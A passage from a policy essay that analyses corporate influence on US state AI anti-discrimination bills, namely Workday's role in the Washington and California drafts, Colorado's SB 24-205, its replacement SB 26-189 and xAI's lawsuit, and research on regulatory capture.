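For the tools they covered, the bills called for impact assessments describing the tool and its risks of discrimination. The vendor and the employer could each write their own. A careful vendor would report the gap between 2 and 8 percent, but a careless one might look only at the recruiter's choices among the final 50 and find nothing wrong. Under the Washington bill, the attorney general could ask for an assessment, but the public could not see it.

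Workday opposed requiring outside audits because the field had no agreed technical standards and no professional standards bound auditors. This was a reasonable objection in 2023, and Rice and colleagues describe the same problem. But the lack of agreed standards also makes a company's assessment of itself hard to judge, and the company has more reason than an outsider to choose a flattering method.

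The remaining clauses concern enforcement. Washington's bill would have required the attorney general to give a company 45 days to correct a violation before suing. California's privacy law once had a similar grace period. Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), a letter from civil-rights, consumer and labour groups, notes that officials brought one enforcement action under that law in its first four years.

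Cody Venzke of the ACLU, a civil liberties group, told The Record that Workday's model and the state bills gave workers no right to sue. His claim was too broad, because Washington's bill banned employers from using a discriminatory tool and let victims sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination law. But the ban did not cover the company that sold the tool. An applicant rejected by a discriminatory tool could have sued the employer, but only the attorney general could have acted against the vendor, and only over its paperwork.

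Workday had a strong interest in how the law divided responsibility. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, is suing the company over more than 100 rejections for jobs he applied for through its software. Workday calls the suit meritless and, according to *Workday AI bias suit suggests hiring lessons for employers*, denied that a company that only screens applicants can be liable for discrimination. But Workday says its work on AI regulation began in 2019, several years before the suit.

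### California rewrites AB 2930

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's first bill, AB 331, would have let individuals sue businesses that used a discriminatory tool. CalChamber (2023), writing for a coalition of business groups, warned that lawsuits and steep fines would have "a significant chilling effect on innovation". The bill died in committee.

When she tried again in February 2024 with AB 2930, she left out the right to sue. *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (He, 2024) reports that this and another change matched requests in the business coalition's letter. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the new bill anyway. *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh et al., 2024) reports that Workday endorsed it after the right to sue was gone. The company argued that private lawsuits would leave technical questions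 to non-expert judges and could produce inconsistent rules.

Microsoft, which had taken no position on AB 331, also supported its successor. Bauer-Kahan said this "takes some of the wind out of the sails of opposition". A legislator facing dozens of hostile trade associations had good reason to want a large software company on her side, which gave Workday and Microsoft some influence over the first draft.

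The groups behind the Consumer Reports letter wanted to cover any tool that was a "contributing factor" in a decision, and asked for independent auditors and a restored right to sue. In April Bauer-Kahan partly granted the first request by replacing "controlling factor" with "substantial factor", meaning anything that could change the outcome. The hiring software in the example would clearly qualify, whatever the recruiter did afterwards. Rice and colleagues trace the new phrase to the 2024 Connecticut bill, so Workday's language did not last there either, although the bill's sponsor had considered Workday's draft.

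Bauer-Kahan also added a ban on selling discriminatory tools. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) notes that the earlier text did not clearly prohibit developers from doing this. By late June the bill no longer required that a company had "specifically developed and marketed" a tool for important decisions, and it gave people the right to an explanation after such a decision.

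| | AB 331 (2023) | AB 2930 as introduced (February 2024) | AB 2930 as amended (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role a tool must play in a decision | Controlling factor | Controlling factor | Substantial factor |
| Ban on discriminatory tools | For deployers | For deployers | For deployers and developers |
| When the state sees an assessment | Within 60 days of completion | On request, within 7 days | On request, within 30 days |
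| Right of individuals to sue under the bill | Yes | No | No |
| Required outside audit | No | No | No |
| Workday's position | Called it "a promising benchmark" | Endorsed it | Would support it only if amended |

Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reports that Workday moved from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of changes already made to the bill. Morse called it "disappointing" that the company could no longer support it. In June, the software trade association BSA complained that the amendments confused the roles of different companies (Culhane, 2024, *BSA Raises Concerns About Workability of California AB 2930*).

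The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) shows how far the coalition had shifted by 2 July. Most of the groups behind the April letter had become supporters, but Workday and Microsoft were not listed as supporters. Opponents included Google, the ACLU's California branch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

Some of the amendments suited vendors. One exempted assessments sent to the state from public records requests. Another let an employer skip its own assessment if the vendor had already done one and the employer used the tool unmodified and as the vendor intended. Established vendors could have advertised this to customers. Workday withdrew its endorsement anyway, so it probably cared more about the wider scope or the new duties on developers.

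*California Lawmakers Propose AI Bill to Combat Algorithmic Bias* (Werner, 2024) reports that the Senate narrowed the bill mainly to employment in August. Health, finance and insurance associations had asked for industry exemptions. The remaining bill focused on hiring and employment, Workday's own market, which we would hardly expect if the company controlled the bill. On 31 August Senator Thomas Umberg had the bill moved to the inactive file, and it did not pass.

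The reversal suggests that Workday could help write a first draft but couldn't stop others from changing it. It doesn't reveal the company's motive, because a company that sincerely wanted a moderate law and one that only wanted to prevent a strict law would both have withdrawn support at this point. It also doesn't show that Workday caused the bill to fail, since the bill had many other opponents.

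Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 1018 of 2025, moved further from Workday's model. It covered tools that "make or facilitate" a decision, the broadest of the three tests that Rice and colleagues compare. According to LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, the bill also included third-party audits, which Workday had called premature, and a right to appeal. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), business groups objected that the bill regulated even low-risk tools and would burden companies "from small business to large".

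### The multistate working group

Workday could also reach many states at once. On 1 March 2024, one of its executives presented the company's ideas to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan network of state legislators chaired by Maroney and convened by the Future of Privacy Forum. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from more than 45 states. It tried to prevent conflicting state laws, so a company that persuaded its members might have to make its case only once. Future of Privacy Forum (2024) describes a steering committee of Democrats and Republicans that set the agenda, with some meetings open to outside experts and others only to lawmakers and their staff.

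Maroney rejected the accusation that he was promoting "industry-written bills". He told Bedayn and colleagues that the Consumer Technology Association had bought advertisements and built a website to defeat the legislation. The association's campaign shows that much of the industry disliked the bills, but one company can shape a bill that most of its industry opposes, as Workday did in California.

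In January 2025 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, publicly challenged Jules Polonetsky, the Forum's chief executive, about its role. On 25 February Polonetsky announced that the Forum would stop supporting the group because misperceptions about it could damage the Forum's reputation for being non-partisan. He wrote that lawmakers had led the work, that federal grants had not paid for it, and that the Forum had played no part in a Texas bill that critics blamed on it.

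Six weeks later Senator Ted Cruz (2025), the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded the Forum's records. He accused it of using federal grants to promote the Biden administration's AI policies and then hiding that it had done so. Cruz wrote that after President Trump took office, the Forum retitled an old press release about the grants and deleted its references to equity. He also suspected that the Forum had left the working group for political reasons.

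Cruz was describing influence by a political movement, not capture by an industry. The edited press release suggests that the Forum wanted to distance itself from Biden's policies, but it isn't evidence about who wrote the state bills. MLex's *US Senator Cruz attacks Future of Privacy Forum AI advocacy* (2025) quotes him as comparing the Forum's advocacy to European rules "such as a pre-approval testing mandate". That comparison poorly describes the Washington and California bills, which had companies assess their own tools and didn't require an agency to approve them.

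Polonetsky said that more than 90 percent of the Forum's funding came from the private sector. That helps answer the charge that it served the government, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about company influence, a question Cruz did not pursue. "Neutral facilitator" also seems too modest, since Rice and colleagues write that the Forum "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Their report cites a paper that Workday published with a consulting firm when it calls assessments and audits critical tools, but it also sets out in full the civil-rights case against the controlling-factor test. This looks more like a company contributing to a debate than dictating its outcome. The group's membership list and the materials companies presented to it would allow a better judgement, but Cruz complained that the Forum had named only the steering committee.

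The group carried on without the Forum. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reports that in May the group's members were preparing an open letter against a federal proposal to suspend enforcement of state AI laws for ten years.

### Too costly for entrants and too weak for applicants?

The bills "irked free-market and consumer groups alike", according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. Free-market critics thought the assessments would slow down new entrants. Consumer and civil-rights groups thought companies could avoid the rules by having a person merely approve the software's choices.

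Both can be right. The cost of an assessment is largely fixed, so it burdens small vendors most, and job applicants may gain little if nobody checks the assessments. Washington's bill excused employers with fewer than 50 staff from writing assessments, and AB 2930 at first excused most employers with fewer than 25, a threshold later raised to 55. Neither bill excused small vendors, so the free-market critics had a stronger case against these bills than against SB 53.

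The two criticisms conflict over the human-review exemption. If any vendor could escape the bill by having a recruiter approve the results, a start-up could too, and it would pay almost nothing. The exemption harms competition only if some companies can use it more easily than others. Workday said it wanted to spare tools that leave a person in control. A start-up that sold fully automated hiring would have been covered by the bill, so a narrow test could have burdened it while sparing Workday. Salop and Scheffman's example of a standard that the dominant firm already meets has the same effect. There is no evidence that Workday chose the test for this reason, and fully automated tools may well need more supervision.

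The civil-rights groups' remedies could also make the entrants' problem worse, because an independent audit is another fixed cost. A cheaper option would be to require vendors or employers to publish each group's pass rate in the software's screening. In the example, a single table would show the gap between 2 and 8 percent and cost far less than a long assessment. Publishing pass rates would work less well for employers with few applicants, or where applicants don't disclose their race or age.

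## Colorado's anti-discrimination law and its repeal

On 17 May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the broad kind of law that California and Washington failed to pass that year. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked closely with Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, who considered Workday's draft while preparing his own bill, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

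The main requirements of SB 24-205 never took effect. The legislature postponed them from February to June 2026, then replaced them in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, so nobody can measure how they would have affected start-ups or job applicants. The best available evidence is what each group asked for and which duties the legislature removed.

### What SB 24-205 required

SB 24-205 covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about Colorado residents. These included decisions about education, jobs, loans, insurance, housing, health care, legal services and essential government services. A system could be a substantial factor if it produced any content that someone used as a basis for the decision. The law would clearly have covered the hiring software in the earlier example, which ranked 1,000 applicants and left the final choice to a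 recruiter.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so a company could violate the law without meaning to discriminate. The law also set specific duties for each group.

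A developer had to tell its customers what data it had used, what the system's limits were, and how it had tested for and reduced discrimination. It also had to publish a summary of how it managed these risks. If it learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and its known customers.

A deployer had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. It had to tell people it was using the system, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and appeal to a human where that was technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company that met the specific duties was presumed to have used reasonable care. The law did not require an outside audit.

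Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could be exempt from the risk-management programme, the yearly assessment and the public statement about their systems. To qualify, they had to use the software as its developer intended, not train it on their own data, and show consumers any comparable assessment the developer had supplied. Exempt deployers still had to use reasonable care, notify people and explain decisions.

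This exemption did not cover small developers, so a three-person start-up selling hiring software had the same duties as Workday. The exemption may even have given small employers a reason to prefer an established vendor that had an assessment ready to give them.

Employers just above the limit also had reason to complain. If the programme and assessments cost $60,000 a year, a firm with 60 staff would pay $1,000 per employee, while one with 6,000 would pay $10. The critics' claim about fixed costs is much stronger here than for California's SB 53.

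### What the governor and the lobbies wanted

Polis signed SB 24-205 "with reservations" and warned that state regulation "in a patchwork across the country" could "deter competition in an open market". People who quote the last phrase as a verdict on the bill usually leave out the reference to a patchwork. Polis was worried that companies would face many different state laws, and he did not claim that Colorado's text favoured established firms.

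He also objected that the law regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, while discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct. He was only partly right, since federal employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination for decades.

Business groups asked Polis to veto the bill. In its letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that legislators had rushed the bill and that nobody had analysed which gaps in existing law it would fill. The complaint about speed was fair, because Rodriguez had introduced the bill less than a month before the session ended. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the Consumer Technology Association also urged Polis to reject it. Opponents often cited small businesses, but the associations opposing the bill also had large companies as members.

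Lenders, who would mostly have been deployers, made a related argument. In a joint industry letter, the American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2024) called AI policy a national discussion and asked the state to keep working with the affected companies. House sponsor Manny Rutinel, in the press release *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (Manny for Colorado, 2024), defended the law as a reasonable standard of transparency and accountability.

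Within a month of the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to revise the law. They wanted it to focus on the developers of high-risk systems and to relieve smaller companies that only used such systems. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser, joined by a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. That August, Weiser called the law "really problematic". The pressure to change it therefore came from leading Democrats, including the attorney general responsible for enforcing it, as well as from industry.

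### Who should pay when software discriminates?

The legislature reconsidered the law in a special session in August 2025. Rodriguez proposed replacing most of it with disclosure requirements, but his bill would also have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for discrimination. Under that rule, a victim can collect the full damages from either company, which then has to recover the other's share.

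Suppose a court awards rejected applicants $10 million and finds the software vendor 70 percent at fault and the employer 30 percent. If each company owes only its own share and the employer is bankrupt, the applicants collect $7 million from the vendor and lose the other $3 million. Under joint and several liability, the vendor would have to pay the full $10 million.

Technology companies opposed this because they did not want to pay for their customers' mistakes. Hospitals, schools and other deployers did not want to be solely responsible for flaws in software they had bought and could not inspect. The two sides failed to agree. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), lawmakers reached consensus only on postponing the law until 30 June 2026.

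Shifting liability to deployers helps all vendors, but it can help large ones more. Suppose an employer can buy hiring software from an established vendor for $100,000 a year or from a start-up for $80,000. Each product has a 1 percent chance per year of leading to a $5 million judgment. The employer trusts the established vendor's record but guesses that the start-up's risk is 2 percent.

If the employer bears all the liability, it adds expected liability costs of $50,000 to the established vendor's price and $100,000 to the start-up's. The established product then seems cheaper, at $150,000 against $180,000. If the vendors bear the liability, each knows its own risk and raises its price by $50,000. The start-up's product is then cheaper, at $130,000 against $150,000. A large vendor may also have enough bargaining power to make customers sign an indemnity, a promise to cover the vendor's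 legal losses.

But the start-up keeps its advantage only if it can pay the damages. If it has just $1 million, it would raise its price by only $10,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. Under joint and several liability, the employer would have to cover the other $4 million, which adds $80,000 if the employer guesses the risk is 2 percent. The start-up's product would then seem to cost $170,000, more than the established one. Insurance could solve much of this problem. Still, a large vendor that resists liability may only be trying to avoid paying damages, and it could give up a competitive advantage by doing so.

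### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block SB 24-205. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the company as "a leading frontier AI developer". Its model, Grok, is a general-purpose system, but the company said customers use it in decisions the law covered. xAI challenged only the duties on developers because it did not consider itself a deployer.

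The complaint has six counts. The first two rely on freedom of speech. xAI argued that the duty of care would force it to change Grok's answers, and that the disclosure rules would force it to take sides in a debate about what discrimination is. Two more counts concern interstate commerce, and a fifth concerns the law's alleged vagueness. In the last, xAI argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because the law exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

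xAI did not argue in any of its counts that the law harmed competition between AI companies. That idea appears only in the background to the claims, in two quotations from Polis's signing statement. In the closest count, xAI asked the court to weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits to Colorado. It cited the cost of changing its products nationwide and the importance of American leadership in AI, but did not argue that smaller rivals would suffer more.

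xAI also asked for an order forbidding enforcement against itself. A ruling that the law was unconstitutional would probably have helped other companies, but an injunction in those terms would have protected only xAI. The company pointed out that it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based outside Colorado, which supported its claim that the state was regulating activity elsewhere. If anything, this describes a law that burdened the leading developers.

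The constitutional claims are separate from the capture argument. A win for xAI would not have shown that SB 24-205 protected incumbents, because a law could violate the First Amendment while burdening every company equally. A constitutional law could also shut out newcomers.

Some of xAI's factual claims were weaker than its legal ones. It said that meeting the duty of care would always require changing a model's training data, internal design or fine-tuning. But in the same paragraph it cited research on reducing bias by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each query, which is far cheaper than retraining. xAI also argued that the disclosures were unnecessary because frontier laboratories already publish reports on bias. Under the theory of raising rivals' costs, that would give those laboratories a reason to support the law.

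Two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department moved to intervene with its own complaint, which alleged an equal protection violation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The court allowed the intervention. President Trump had singled out Colorado's law in a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the intervention as the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI.

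xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser then jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines, because legislators might soon replace the law. Four days later Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered that the state could not investigate or penalise violations that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

Attorney General Weiser gave up little by agreeing with a company not to enforce the law against it, though a critic might see the agreement as capture. The law was not yet in force, and he had wanted to change it for two years. He had also said he would fight the administration if it withheld federal money from Colorado because of the law.

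### What the replacement dropped and kept

xAI's lawsuit did not produce the central change. A working group convened by Polis had published a draft on 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued, that already removed the duty to reduce discrimination. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, who had not yet introduced a bill. Rodriguez sponsored the replacement, members of both parties joined him, and Rutinel was among the supporters in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May.

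The table compares SB 24-205 with the text of the new law in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Role a tool must play in a decision | Substantial factor, including any content used as a basis | More than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
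| Risk-management programme and yearly assessment | Deployers | Dropped, though both sides must keep compliance records for three years |
| Information from developer to deployer | Uses, data, limits, and tests for discrimination | Uses, categories of training data, limits, and instructions for human review |
| Developer's public summary and reports of discrimination to the state | Yes | Dropped |
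| Notice to the person affected | Before the decision and after an unfavourable one | Kept, with an explanation due within 30 days |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Exemption for small firms | Deployers under 50 employees, from some duties | None based on size |
| Right of individuals to sue under the law | No | No |
| Time to correct a violation | No general grace period | 60 days where a cure is possible, until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |
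| Liability in discrimination suits under other state laws | Not divided between the companies | Divided by relative fault |

Developers of general-purpose models gained the most. The new law excludes chatbots that answer consumers' questions if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. xAI's consumer terms already contained that ban. Its business terms did not expressly include one, but a developer owes documentation to business customers only if it marketed, configured, sold or otherwise supplied the system for such decisions.

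A vendor of hiring software can't use this exclusion, because it sells its product for that purpose. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on Grok could therefore have to document it, while xAI would have no such duty. The rule is reasonable, since the start-up knows how employers will use the tool, but it still favours the larger company. xAI would lose the exclusion if it contracted to supply Grok for decisions about loans or housing, and it told the court that it was winning customers in those fields.

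Some deployers received their own exemptions. Insurers that comply with an existing Colorado law on discriminatory algorithms count as complying with this one in their insurance business. Lenders can use the notices that federal credit law already requires if those notices contain the same information, and schools can use their existing procedures for student records. These provisions mostly avoid duplicate paperwork. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the earlier law lacked such accommodations or left them underdeveloped.

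The exemption for hospitals is harder to explain as a way to avoid duplication, because HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not require anyone to test an algorithm for bias. The exemption frees health-care organisations covered by HIPAA from most duties except in employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice about advanced technology, and more information when software helps decide who gets financial assistance. The exemption also covers companies that provide services to hospitals, so it helps some software vendors.

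Small employers lost their exemption, but the legislature also removed the expensive duties that the exemption had spared them. They now have to keep records, notify applicants, explain rejections and offer human review where reasonable. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses covered by that state's privacy law. Colorado has no comparable size threshold, so a small firm could face lighter obligations in California.

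The liability clauses are a compromise. Developers avoided a new rule of joint and several liability, and they aren't responsible when a customer uses their software in a way they neither intended nor contracted for. But the law expressly states that a developer may be liable under state anti-discrimination law. This matters because Workday has disputed such liability in Derek Mobley's lawsuit.

The law also voids contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. This provision does more than any other in the new law to limit large vendors' advantage. A powerful vendor can no longer make a small employer cover the vendor's fault, or attract customers by promising to cover theirs, which a start-up could hardly do. Companies may still buy insurance.

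### The case for a duty of care and audits

Applicants lost the most from the removal of the duty of care. In the hiring example, the software passed 2 percent of older applicants to the recruiter and 8 percent of younger ones. Under SB 26-189, each rejected applicant can learn how the software contributed to the decision, correct wrong data and ask for human review. But none of them can tell from their own rejection that the software passed older applicants at a lower rate. A company with a duty to look for foreseeable discrimination would have a reason to compare the groups.

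Advocates want independent audits because a company can choose a flattering way to test its own product. SB 24-205 would have left the assessment to the deployer or someone it hired, so its repeal removed a requirement to investigate but not an independent check.

The new notices may help applicants somewhat. On request, a deployer must name the software, its version and its developer, if it has that information. A lawyer who collected hundreds of rejections involving the same product might find a pattern, but only after the harm had occurred and only if enough people had requested this information.

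Supporters of these duties can point to lawsuits that xAI itself cited as proof that the subject is controversial. In one, plaintiffs allege that State Farm's fraud-detection software subjected Black policyholders to extra paperwork and delays. Another alleged that SafeRent's tenant-screening scores disadvantaged some applicants. SafeRent agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million without admitting liability. Along with the Workday case, these suits show a plausible problem, but allegations and settlements don't measure how common it is.

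xAI cited a laboratory study in which Anthropic's engineers gave Claude 2 simulated decisions, such as whether to increase a person's credit. In some scenarios the model favoured women and people who were not white. The result supports testing, because nobody could have known in advance which groups the model would favour. The study is weak evidence about current products, since Claude 2 is an old model and the decisions were not real.

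The complaint also noted a real weakness in SB 24-205, which contained no legislative findings that AI systems were causing discrimination. xAI suggested that Colorado could test models itself and publish the results. The state could do this with a public chatbot, but it could not easily test an employer's customised hiring tool on that employer's applicants without access to both.

### Rules adopted in November 2026

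The new law left important details to the attorney general's rules, so business and consumer groups kept arguing about when software "materially influences" a decision, the test for whether the law applies. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. With so little additional staff, the department may have to rely heavily on companies to explain their own systems.

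The department proposed rules on 11 August and revised them on 6 October. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the revised draft presumed that software had materially influenced a decision if the person deciding saw the software's score or recommendation and made a matching decision. An employer could rebut this presumption, but not merely by showing that a manager had also interviewed everyone. The easiest way around the bills modelled on Workday's text was to have a person approve the software's choice, which the draft would have prevented. An employer that used a staffing firm's software would also have remained responsible for complying.

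In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department to narrow the presumption and to allow at least 12 months between publication of the rules and the first obligations, or provide some other form of relief. The department had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but he pointed out that such a promise doesn't bind future enforcement. He also rightly noted that the department had published no estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. Without one, neither side could say how much small firms would pay.

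Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted stronger rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations, which had welcomed the rulemaking in July in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), called for them in October. At the hearing on 26 October, some speakers wanted the test to depend on how far people relied on the software, while others defended the presumption, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Banks asked for exemptions to avoid overlap with federal credit rules.

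The department adopted the rules on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company refusing human review as commercially unreasonable must support its decision with specific evidence, and that the rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. Industry did not get everything it wanted, since the rules keep the law's effective date of 1 January 2027.

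Enforcement may start later, because Weiser can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on any request from xAI for an injunction. The company has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request and, if necessary, amend its complaint, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 27 November. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 December. xAI would need new arguments, because the new law omits the duty of care and the exemption for diversity efforts that the company attacked in April.

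### A burden on small firms or a win for powerful ones?

Judging by its text, SB 24-205 would probably have burdened small vendors and medium-sized employers more, relative to their size, than large ones, though nobody observed this effect. An uneven burden is not enough to show capture. The law's opponents included the national business lobby and a frontier developer, and there is no good evidence that a large company sought the law to keep rivals out.

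The story that powerful companies weakened the law fits the result better. Frontier developers were relieved of a duty of care, hospitals gained a broad exemption, and the Justice Department sided with xAI in court. Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence that industry caused the change and that the change harmed the public. But Polis had doubts before any court case, small businesses had real grievances, and the original sponsor wrote the replacement. The best places to look for capture are the hospital exemption and the terms on general-purpose models, and the working group's drafts and correspondence could show who asked for them.

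The legislature could also have helped small firms without relieving large ones by keeping the duty of care and exempting small vendors from the assessments and paperwork, much as California reserves its heaviest safety duties for large developers. One objection is that a small vendor's software can reject just as many applicants as a large vendor's. That objection would justify keeping some duty of care for every vendor, but Colorado removed the duty for all of them.

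## Capture by blocking or weakening rules

David Sacks and others accuse leading AI companies of seeking rules that burden their rivals. Many critics of the industry reply that companies more often capture policy by preventing rules or weakening them, a practice the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on LessWrong, is named after a related tactic, in which an industry complains of regulatory capture to escape regulation.

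Blocking a rule can harm the public more than bending it. In the earlier example of a reporting law, the public lost 20 because companies bent the law, but would have lost the full net benefit of 60 if they had blocked it. Companies also have a simpler motive for blocking a law, which is to avoid its cost. When all nine firms in the worked example had already paid to enter their market, the law cost each of them 44, so together they could have spent almost 396 to defeat it and still gained.

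Blocking or weakening a rule is capture only if the rule would have served the public, since a company that defeats a bad bill may benefit everyone.

### What experts feared in early 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including one group interview. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

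Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. Companies set the agenda when they tell lawmakers that regulation would let China win, or publish their own safety policies as a template for future law. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. The high status of technical experts and executives and influence over the media each came up in seven. Only four experts thought donations were already an important channel.

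Most of those interviewed feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they weren't trying to protect themselves from competitors. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with the cost of "billion-dollar training runs". But a former congressional staffer suspected that large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors would have to match them.

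*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, agrees that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competitors in recent decades. Its greater concern is that other groups, including lawyers, teachers and doctors whose work AI threatens, would capture such a regulator.

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024, before California voted on SB 1047 and before developers had anything like their present revenue. The first expert's reason for doubting that companies want moats therefore no longer holds. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might not have agreed on which outcomes counted as capture. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that point.

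A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), examined 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. But regulation sometimes does stifle innovation, as the study of Europe's data protection law and new apps suggests. Counting how often companies make the argument doesn't show that it is wrong or that lawmakers gave in to them.

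*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower theory that companies gain control by overwhelming regulators with technical information. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies can control the flow of information to regulators through public comments alone. This fits the earlier interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. The comments reveal little about private meetings, and the study did not test whether they changed any rule.

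### Safety research as a reason to wait

Sacks claims that Anthropic talks about danger to obtain regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue nearly the opposite, that companies use safety techniques and the language around them to keep regulation away. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between changing a law and avoiding it by arranging one's conduct to fall outside it.

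Their argument about evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do, begins with a company publishing a framework that promises more safeguards if tests reveal a dangerous ability. The promise is worth little unless the tests are reliable, so the company stresses their rigour. OpenAI, for example, called its evaluations "science-backed". But when legislators propose binding rules, companies describe the same science as too young. Anthropic wrote about SB 1047 that the "nascency" of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Government institutes and academics, some of them funded by companies, then work on improving the tests. Their work makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible, while binding rules are delayed until the science matures.

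The two descriptions of the science are compatible. A test may be good enough to show that one model can help someone build a weapon, but not good enough to show that another model can't. A company could reasonably add safeguards because of such a test and still object to fines based on it. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the techniques fail to protect people.

One way to tell a sincere objection from a delaying tactic is to ask the company what evidence would make the science mature enough for a law. Anthropic later gave SB 1047 cautious approval and in 2026 proposed mandatory testing, which counts against the theory that it only wanted delay.

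Yew and Judge also give an example of avoidance. In federated learning, users' devices train a model locally and send back only the resulting adjustments, so the company never holds the underlying data. In 2021 Google told European officials that prioritizing such privacy techniques would make it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" in the draft AI Act. Google was right about the technical difficulty, but accepting its argument could have let a company escape inspection by choosing a particular training method. The final Act did not expressly exempt these techniques, though it did exempt many open-source systems, as Google had also requested.

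### Does catastrophic risk distract lawmakers from discrimination?

An older charge is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers objected that it ignored the people existing systems were already hurting. The argument is that lawmakers who spend their time on extinction risk will leave biased hiring and lending software alone.

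*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) makes a similar charge, that safety research concentrates on misuse and existential risk and neglects jobs and inequality. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the focus on generating text and images means police and military uses go unnoticed.

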